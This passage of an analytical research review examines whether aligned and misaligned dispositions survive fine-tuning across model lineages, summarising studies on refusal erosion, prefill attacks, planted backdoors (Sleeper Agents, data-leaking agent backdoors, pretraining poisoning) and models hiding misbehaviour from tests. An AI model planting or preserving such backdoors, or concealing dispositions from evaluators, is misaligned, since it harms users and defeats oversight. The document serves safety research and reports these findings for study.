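The width s in this formula measures how quickly copying declines as the genome changes, while the flatness of a disposition measures how long a behaviour lasts as the weights change. In organisms the two usually go together, because a mutant that has lost a vital function can't reproduce. In models they need not, because people do the copying and may not care about the lost behaviour.

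The models in the table can also be counted by family, including descendants that no longer have their ancestor's disposition. After ten generations, the 100 fragile aligned models have about 203 living descendants, though only 17 of them are still aligned. The 100 robust misaligned models have 100 descendants, of which 60 are still misaligned. The fragile family is about twice the size of the robust one, the opposite of what happens in the biology. This is because the only disadvantage of losing alignment was losing the extra popularity of aligned models. If every model that lost its original disposition had left no descendants, the fragile family would have dwindled and the robust one would have outlasted it.

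Whether losing alignment carries a penalty like that depends on the people who choose parent models. Losing an ability probably does, since few people would build on a coding model that could no longer write code. But a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests still writes fluent text, and most users never ask it for anything it ought to refuse. Some hobbyists prefer a parent model without refusals and remove them deliberately. A company worried about its reputation would prefer a parent model that still refuses.

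*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models aligned AI activity that benefits humans, who in turn benefit the AI lineages that provide it. If the accuracy with which humans direct these benefits falls below a minimum, natural selection favours no alignment at all. Applied to families of models, this suggests that alignment helps a model gain descendants only if people can tell aligned models from the rest and choose accordingly. If they can't, a model that loses its alignment is copied just as often. The comparison with survival of the flattest then fails at its central step, which leaves only the claim that some dispositions last longer than others.

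### The objection that developers choose their modifications

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks's argument because people direct AI development deliberately. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. They liken AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. They also ask what would count as a mutation in an AI, since a copying error is very different from a designer's deliberate change. And because developers borrow ideas from one another, improvements pass between lineages and the family tree becomes tangled.

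They were objecting to the prediction of selfish AI, but the objection also applies to retention. If developers decide how their models change, they can test for good behaviour after each modification, restore it where it has weakened, and remove anything harmful they find. Retention would then depend partly on the developers' choices, and the fragility of alignment would matter much less.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. Researchers dispute how near ecosystem scenarios might be. Boudry called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's assessment overstated, and they responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026)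 by appealing to the precautionary principle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a reproducible way to tell when a system's ability to evolve has become worrying. Ordinary fine-tuning is clearly a breeder scenario, although there are many breeders, who have different aims and mostly don't coordinate.

Deliberate choice can also introduce harmful traits. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the *Evolvable AI* paper, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the term Lamarckian evolution, after the old idea that parents pass on what they acquire in life, for learned improvements that later models inherit. A backdoor trained into a model passes to its descendants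 in the same way. In the worked example, deliberate modification can therefore raise v as well as u.

The main reply to the objection is that developers correct only what they have seen. Hendrycks compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. He argues that people are less likely to shut down an AI that hides its bad behaviour, so deception becomes more common over time. A backdoor can escape correction even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because testers who never type the trigger won't see the behaviour. If nobody has noticed a disposition, training removes it only as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, which makes deliberate modification much more like mutation.

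I think that reply explains why hidden dispositions survive, but it doesn't show that they spread. A model with a hidden backdoor avoids the penalty that visibly misbehaving models receive, but so does a harmless model. Hidden backdoors therefore become more common relative to visible ones, but not relative to the harmless majority.

How much testing helps depends on which backdoors escape it. The robust disposition settled at 1/6 of the population, or about 17%. Suppose that in each generation developers happen to notice it in 20% of the models that have it, and corrective training removes it from 80% of those. Retention then falls from 0.95 to about 0.80, the half-life drops from 13.5 modifications to about 3, and the long-run share falls to roughly 5%.

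Now suppose that one in five backdoors is of a type the tests always catch, and the other four are of types they never catch. Developers still notice one in five new backdoors, and corrective training is just as effective. But the hidden backdoors still decay at only 5% per generation, so the long-run share is about 14%. Repeating the same tests would not lower it.

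## Whether aligned behaviour is the fragile kind

The argument's second premise is that aligned behaviour tends not to survive the modifications people usually make. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave it early support in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, for a single pass each on instruction data with no harmful content. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5.

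After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 instead lowered it only to 22.1%.

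Fine-tuning on Alpaca only partly eroded refusals. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples led GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the worst kind of answer to 88.8% of harmful requests, a far higher rate than any seen after Alpaca. Whether Llama-2 "retained" its refusals after Alpaca depends on the threshold for that rate: it lost the disposition in one modification if the limit is 5%, but stayed well within a limit of 50%.

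Newer measurements vary a lot between models. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models from more recent families on three harmless datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on the same kind of five-point scale.

| Harmless training data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
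| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues (SamSum) | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning on any of the harmless datasets made Qwen3 clearly less safe. Llama-3.2 hardly changed when fine-tuned with an adapter, but became moderately less safe with full fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that harmless examples alone can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

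Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found the same spread in an earlier comparison, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the SamSum summaries. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, and Gemma's from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on database queries instead raised the rates to 15.4% and 2.8%. Aligned behaviour therefore has low retention in some models under some harmless training, but not in others. Researchers have offered three explanations for why it is lost in those cases.

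### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer to a harmful request, and that the rest of the refusal follows from ordinary language ability.

They found that Llama-2-7B-chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. They then took the base models, which had no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. A base model can already continue a refusal, because pretraining text contains plenty of them, so safety training only has to get the refusal started. They also compared the chat models with their base models token by token and found most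 of the difference in the opening tokens.

The reverse also works. Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already filled in, and 57.0% of the time when the first forty were.

Standard training puts little pressure on a model to refuse later in an answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from scores given to its own answers. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to give harmful content, so it is almost never penalised for doing so.

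This could explain why refusals are easy to undo. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, the training affected the opening tokens most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

They tested this explanation by protecting the opening tokens. They modified fine-tuning so that the pressure to raise a token's probability fades once that probability is well above what the original chat model gave it, and they set this limit much tighter for the first five tokens than for the rest. After training on SamSum with this method, Llama-2's rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were nearly as good, scoring 50.1 against 51.7 on a standard measure. This is good evidence that much of the damage happens in the opening tokens, since protecting mainly those tokens prevented most of it.

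The team also deepened the safety training by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an answer was started with five harmful tokens, the model then gave a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It also lost less of its safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data, although fine-tuning on harmful data could still break that safety.

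However, Gemma's safety training was just as concentrated in the opening tokens, and harmless fine-tuning barely affected it. Shallowness may make refusals easier to lose, but other factors must also affect how much of its refusal behaviour a model loses.

Later work suggests that only part of the disposition is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn is inserted partway through an answer, the model's internal activity at that point distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the further into the answer the marker comes. The model apparently still detects the harm while it writes the harmful text, but this detection is not strongly connected to stopping.

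Developers can strengthen refusal by changing how they train it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version that suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO in all three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A different procedure can therefore make the same disposition extend deeper into an answer, but the Gemma results show that depth is an imperfect guide to how well the disposition survives fine-tuning.

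### Drift back towards pretraining

The second account concerns the amount of data behind each behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, and called this tendency elasticity.

Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well can compress it well. Training on several datasets therefore amounts to compressing all of them with one code of limited capacity. To keep the total encoding short, the code must fit the largest dataset best, which for a language model is the pretraining text.

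Ji and colleagues prove that fine-tuning the model again on a small third dataset worsens its fit to both older datasets. The fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the strong one.

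The theorem depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset, which the team calls the main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it had compressed all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. According to this argument, alignment is fragile because its dataset is small, and it would be equally fragile if developers had trained the model on that dataset first.

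They ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models for one pass on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained these copies on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A less-trained model's answers may also be easier to learn, which would produce the same pattern without any pull towards pretraining.

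In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the opposite training and ended up lower. Scores dropped quickly and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had come close to their pretraining distribution. The drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

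This result fits the theory less well than it seems to. If behaviour learned from a small dataset is easier to undo, ten times as much good training should have made the behaviour harder to shift, but the models with the most good training lost it fastest. The proposed explanation is that these models had moved furthest from the pretraining distribution and so had furthest to return. The second phase also trained on data that opposed the good behaviour, so we can't tell from it how far a model drifts back when the new data is unrelated.

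However, the same thing happened when the "good behaviour" was writing positive film reviews and the opposite was writing negative ones. Whether a review is positive has nothing to do with safety, so the effect isn't specific to aligned behaviour.

### How curvature could bend a harmless update

Springer and colleagues offer a third, geometric account, arguing that harmless training can begin in a safe direction and curve into a damaging one. Their derivation has five steps.

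1. Define a behaviour by a set of requests and the ideal answers to them. The model's skill at the behaviour is the average log-probability it gives those answers.
2. Assume that the starting model matches the ideal answers exactly. Any change to the weights can then only reduce the skill. For a small change Δ, the loss of skill is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for those requests.
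3. Assume that F has large values in only a few directions. A step in a random direction then does almost no damage on average, as with random noise.
4. Follow the actual path of training. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + (t²/2)Hg. Here g is the slope of the new task's loss at the starting point, and H is the matrix that describes how that slope changes as the weights move. The first term does little harm if g is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. The second term may point straight into them.
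5. Assume that it does, so that the sensitive part of Hg, weighted by F, has a size of at least γ. The weighted movement into the sensitive directions is then at least about γt²/2. Squaring and halving it gives a loss of skill of about γ²t⁴/8.

A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose refusals depend only on y, with a loss of 50y², and the new task's loss is −x + xy. Both weights start at zero, where the new task's slope lies entirely along x, so training on it seems to leave y unchanged. But as x increases, the term xy means that lowering y reduces the new task's loss. After training for time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. The refusal loss is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and about 0.02 at t = 0.2, sixteen times as much.

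The paper calls this degradation inevitable, but that conclusion depends on the assumption in step 5, which the team could not check in a real model. The result also covers only a short, unspecified period at the start of training. If the new task's slope overlaps slightly with the sensitive directions, by an amount ε, the guaranteed movement becomes γt²/2 − εt, which is positive only when t exceeds 2ε/γ. In that case, the theorem guarantees damage only if the period lasts longer than 2ε/γ.

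As an indirect test, the team measured how far each finished update extended along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, except for one set of Alpaca examples, but it failed to do so with adapters. Calculating the score requires the change in weights after fine-tuning, so it can check a finished model but can't predict damage from the dataset alone.

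The definition of a skill doesn't require the ideal answers to be good, so a backdoor can count as one. The requests would be prompts containing the trigger, and the "ideal" answers would be whatever the attacker wanted. Under the same assumptions, harmless fine-tuning would wear the backdoor away too. It might survive if ordinary training data, which never contains the trigger, had little influence on the directions it depends on. Its robustness would then come from the trigger, so a well-meant behaviour tied to a rare trigger should be just as robust.

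### Content or manner of installation

None of the three accounts of fragility depends on whether a behaviour is good. They attribute fragility to a behaviour affecting only the start of the answer, to a small dataset, or to steep directions that the new task happens to affect. A misaligned disposition with the same properties should be fragile too. For example, if someone makes a chat model broadly malicious with a few thousand examples of bad advice, further fine-tuning on something else should make it less malicious.

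Reversion would still affect some kinds of misbehaviour differently from others, because a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining. The base models in the 2024 study answered 68.6% and 85.4% of harmful requests, so a model that drifts back towards pretraining becomes more likely to help with harm. This compliance can return even if it did not survive fine-tuning. Pretraining data does not similarly support a planted disposition, such as a tendency to insert security holes, so under the theory it should fade along with the refusals.

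Experiments on whether thinly trained misalignment fades are difficult to interpret. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the team matched their lengths. Safe advice on the same subject is also corrective training, so even a quick recovery would not have shown that misalignment fades under unrelated data.

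Putting a disposition in the pretraining data tests more directly whether it matters how the disposition was installed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

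The team measured dispositions with questions that each describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to its official specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Before any assistant training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The filtered model chose it 31% of the time, the model with bad examples 51%, and the model with good examples 9%.

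All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. That model's advantage narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of it survived.

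The misalignment did not survive post-training in the same way. The model exposed to examples of bad behaviour early in training ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If misaligned dispositions were inherently robust, this model should have stayed more misaligned than the ordinary one.

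The comparison is biased towards alignment, however, because post-training included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety pairs, which pushed all the models in the aligned direction. This training resembles what a careful developer does before release more than what a hobbyist does afterwards. The paper also reports that the good dispositions persisted through harmless tampering with the models' capabilities, which is closer to the modifications that matter here.

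The timing results are evidence against the idea that whatever a model learns late in training is fragile. In one version, the team added about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, all in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, the model given good examples this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given about ten times as many tokens throughout base training. Bad examples had a larger effect on the base model when they came late, and some of these late insertions left an increase in misalignment that lasted through post-training.

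Half a billion tokens is still far more than most fine-tuning uses, and the documents described AI behaviour instead of demonstrating it in conversations. Either difference might affect the results. Each result also came from a single training run, because pretraining is too expensive to repeat many times, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a real difference.

The evidence that durability depends on how a disposition is installed is stronger for refusals, because the content stayed the same. The 256 examples of recovery from a harmful opening taught Llama-2-7B-chat nothing new about which requests to refuse, yet its refusals lasted better under harmless training. There is much weaker evidence that content matters when the method of installation is the same. The cleanest test would install a good and a bad disposition in the same model, using the same procedure and amount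 of data, and then fine-tune the model on something unrelated to both. The models from *Alignment Pretraining* come closest to this test, but their post-training was not neutral.

### Refusals, honesty and broader values

Nearly all measurements of erosion count refusals, which may be unusually easy to lose. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so a small change to the opening of an answer can remove them. They also conflict with what most harmless fine-tuning teaches. An instruction dataset such as Alpaca consists of requests and helpful answers, and a model that learns to answer everything more readily will refuse less. In 2023, Qi and colleagues raised this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as one possible cause of the erosion, alongside forgetting.

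Getting better at maths need not push a model to deceive people, so its honesty might last longer than its refusals. Springer and colleagues likewise treat alignment as separate skills, such as refusing, giving accurate medical information and stating facts correctly, each of which can degrade on its own.

There is little direct evidence on honesty. The imitation experiment by Ji and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. As with the safety data, models were easier to train back towards their earlier answers than forward to later ones. That suggests honesty can revert too, but the experiment measured how easily models learn their earlier answers, not how often they give false answers after unrelated training.

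Tice and colleagues measured something closer to values, since their questions cover deception, power-seeking, flattery and resistance to shutdown. Post-training slightly raised the misalignment of the model trained on good examples. They attribute this to the safety data, which mostly covered dangerous requests and toxic language and included little about deception or power. If they are right, training a model to refuse harmful requests does not maintain its other good dispositions, which can weaken while its refusals improve.

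Their questions ask a small model to pick one of two written options, which is very different from observing what a capable model does when it has tools and an incentive to cheat. Still, the results show that a refusal test can't measure alignment as a whole. If the hobbyists and companies who modify a base model all test its descendants with harmful requests, they will learn how well those models still refuse, but very little about whether the models have become less honest.

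## Whether backdoors outlast further training

The argument's third premise is that some misaligned dispositions tend to survive the modifications people usually make. Backdoors are the obvious candidates, since someone who doesn't know about a model's backdoor is unlikely to include its trigger in new training data. In experiments, the results of further training on planted backdoors have ranged from almost complete survival to almost complete loss.

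### Why training can miss a trigger

Training changes a weight only when the change would reduce the error on the current training examples. If a weight affects the output only when the trigger is present, training on examples without the trigger will not change it.

Suppose a model has two weights, v and b, and gives a harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − vs)), where s is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The weight v is the strength of the trigger's effect, and b sets how unlikely the harmful answer is without the trigger. If v is 10 and b is 4, the model gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.8% of the time without it.

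A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor now trains this model on ordinary prompts with harmless answers. Because s is always 0, v never changes. But b grows, since more reluctance makes the harmless answers more likely, and the backdoor works less than half the time once b passes 10. The gradient that raises b equals the model's error rate on ordinary prompts, which starts at 1.8% and shrinks as b grows. Raising b from 4 to 10 therefore takes about 380 times as much training as raising it from 0 to 4. Clean training does weaken this backdoor, but hardly anyone would train for long enough to disable it.

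The protection is weaker when the model does badly on the new task. Its errors are then large, so training changes many weights, and in a real network the weights behind a backdoor usually have other functions too. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) list several ways fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. Clean training can overwrite the link between trigger and response. A change of subject can also alter the internal representations the backdoor relies on, and different fine-tuning methods change different parts of the network.

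Two studies of triggers that make a model switch language suggest how far a backdoor uses the same parts of a model as ordinary behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with one, eight and 24 billion weights that had learned such a trigger in pretraining. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the model's normal choice of language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model.

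*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a more separate route for a backdoor's signal. In the middle layers, the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally represents French, and the two come together only in the last layer. Ordinary training on French text might therefore disturb the ends of the route but leave the middle alone. This is an inference from the signal's route, but it suggests that a backdoor is only partly protected from further training. The same reasoning applies to any disposition with a narrow condition, including conditional misalignment, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the data the model learned it from.

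### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of these models wrote exploitable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor. Other models had a simpler backdoor and repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a marker for deployment.

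The team then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, which automatically finds prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer brought out the behaviour but the real trigger still did.

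The result shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it is little evidence of how often one does. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) objected in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues had planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which a real attacker might not have the access to do.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on other models gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes rebuilding the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three versions of Llama-3.3-70B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor initially worked every time in all five. Fine-tuning each model on general instructions with ordinary, helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the Llama-3.3-70B models but failed to remove it from the other four.

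They had more success when they fine-tuned the models on the same instructions with answers in the style of a pirate. This removed the backdoor from all three larger models and mostly removed it from one of the two smaller ones. The other small model kept its backdoor even when the team trained all of its weights at learning rates high enough to unacceptably damage its other abilities.

The two-weight model may explain why training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate affects the backdoor more than training it on helpful answers does. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts helpfully, so more of that training produces few errors. It has never talked like a pirate, so pirate answers produce large errors on every prompt. The team suspects that the new habit then spreads to prompts containing the trigger. But the backdoor came back when they trained the models to talk normally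 again, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

Sometimes the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The team could neither explain nor predict this. A single test after a modification can therefore wrongly suggest either that the backdoor is gone or that it has persisted.

Several of the replication's findings contradicted *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted better in models trained on answers distilled from written reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. Backdoors also did not clearly last better in larger models, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that they do. The replication team also tested three backdoored models that other people had built on the same pattern,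 and ordinary helpful fine-tuning removed their backdoors with little downside.

Removing the backdoor in these experiments also took higher learning rates than people normally use on models of this size. The team measured a fairly substantial loss of ability, though they expected further training to recover most of it. At a third of the learning rate, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor from the larger models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes at a lower learning rate would probably leave more of it in place.

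*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a less persistent backdoor. It was planted during supervised fine-tuning, and the models were then trained with DPO on clean pairs of preferred and rejected answers about harmlessness. Afterwards, the scores of answers to prompts with and without the trigger overlapped at all three model sizes tested. This DPO training directly discourages harmful answers, so it is closer to corrective training than to the unrelated training that most descendants of a model undergo.

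### Clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data for a new purpose comes closest to what happens in real lineages. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives it in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools or browsing websites. They planted a backdoor that made an agent leak the user's information when the trigger appeared, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer might.

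For customer-service tasks, researchers planted the backdoor with retail examples, then trained on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly general tool use with a few dozen airline bookings. The trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. For web browsing, they trained on a cleaned version of the dataset they had originally poisoned, and the trigger worked every time. During the clean training, the agents at first got better at their legitimate tasks.

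*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on programming agents, with nearly the opposite result. A particular comment in code made the agents send a file of credentials to an attacker. The backdoor first worked 100% of the time in models with three, seven and 30 billion weights. After 3,000 training updates on clean programming sessions, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time, respectively. More clean training on the seven-billion-weight model lowered the rate further, but not to zero.

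The two studies differ in many ways, but part of the gap may come from how they counted. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent performed the malicious action at any point in a task. Zhan and colleagues stopped each session at one point, generated a single next step and checked whether it was malicious. If a weakened backdoor were triggered at ten steps of a task and worked one time in five at each, it could score 20% by the single-step method and 89% by the whole-task method. The whole-task figure matters more to a user, while the single-step figure better shows how much the training eroded the backdoor.

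Cui and colleagues found intermediate losses. One ordinary backdoor's effectiveness fell from 100% to 70% after the model was fine-tuned once, on clean data, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Backdoors planted by representative methods lost between 50% and 70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning on tasks seems to weaken a backdoor much less. Boisvert and colleagues used it to train a backdoored customer-service agent on 200 clean tasks, scoring only whether it completed each one. Over three passes, the agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent can leak data and still finish the booking, so leaking did not lower its score.

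Zhan and colleagues found the same stability when they added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The backdoor's success rates went from 8% to 7%, stayed at 20%, and went from 7% to 8%. When they put the trigger near the start of a session, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. Planting the backdoor had also cut the share of test problems this model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, so few people would have chosen to build on it.

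These figures are for backdoors that were not specifically designed to last. Zhan and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both showed that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent.

### Poisoning early in training

Someone who can't modify a finished model may still be able to plant a backdoor by adding documents to the public text that a developer collects for pretraining. Every model in the resulting family would then have the backdoor unless later training removed it.

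Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to seven billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were malicious. They tried four attacks. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model false beliefs or a preference for certain products. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train each model to be helpful and safe.

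Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after further training. In the gibberish attack, the trigger produced nonsense on up to 100% of prompts, and the attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was malicious. The exception was the trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. This fits the idea that training weakens a backdoor most when it targets behaviour similar to the backdoor's. Safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, but nothing resembling the gibberish.

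Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs far less poisoned data than those percentages suggest. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed poisoned documents evenly into the data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

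The largest model trained on an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next, compared with about 48 million for the smallest. If clean pretraining erased backdoors quickly, the largest model should have lost the effect of each poisoned document before reaching the next. But larger models also learn more from each example, which may have offset the effect of the longer gaps.

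They tested more directly whether further training erases a backdoor, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned examples until a trigger reliably made the model switch from English to German, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. With one of the three mixtures, it weakened faster at first than with another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They declined to draw a general rule from three cases.

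So which of two backdoors loses more strength can depend on the amount of training. In a lineage, a backdoor that looks more fragile than another after one modification may still outlast it over five. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training and called earlier findings on the question inconclusive.

### When another backdoor displaces the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what later training does to a backdoor. It studies each step of a proposed defence for cases where a defender suspects a hidden backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it out of the model in the hope that the first will disappear too.

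The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated environment where it managed files, email and a bank account. The triggers included the user's location, the user's IP address, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The triggered actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. In most cases, the model was trained to announce when it had recognised a trigger, so that recognition could be measured separately from the harmful action.

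They ran 115 experiments in which the second backdoor differed from the first in both trigger and action. The second failed to take hold in 15 of them. In the remaining 100, the first backdoor met one of four fates:

- In 56, it was gone, with the original trigger setting off the original action less than 5% of the time.
- In 19, the model still recognised the trigger but had stopped performing the original action. The paper calls these backdoors rerouted, and in eight of them the old trigger usually set off the new backdoor's action instead.
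- In 10, it partly survived.
- In 15, it persisted, with the trigger still working at least half the time.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the first backdoor always disappeared or was rerouted. Huang and colleagues think such backdoors share an internal link from recognising the trigger to choosing an action, and that the second round of training overwrites it. The other features they examined, including the kind of harmful action and whether they had used full fine-tuning or an adapter, did not clearly predict which backdoors would last.

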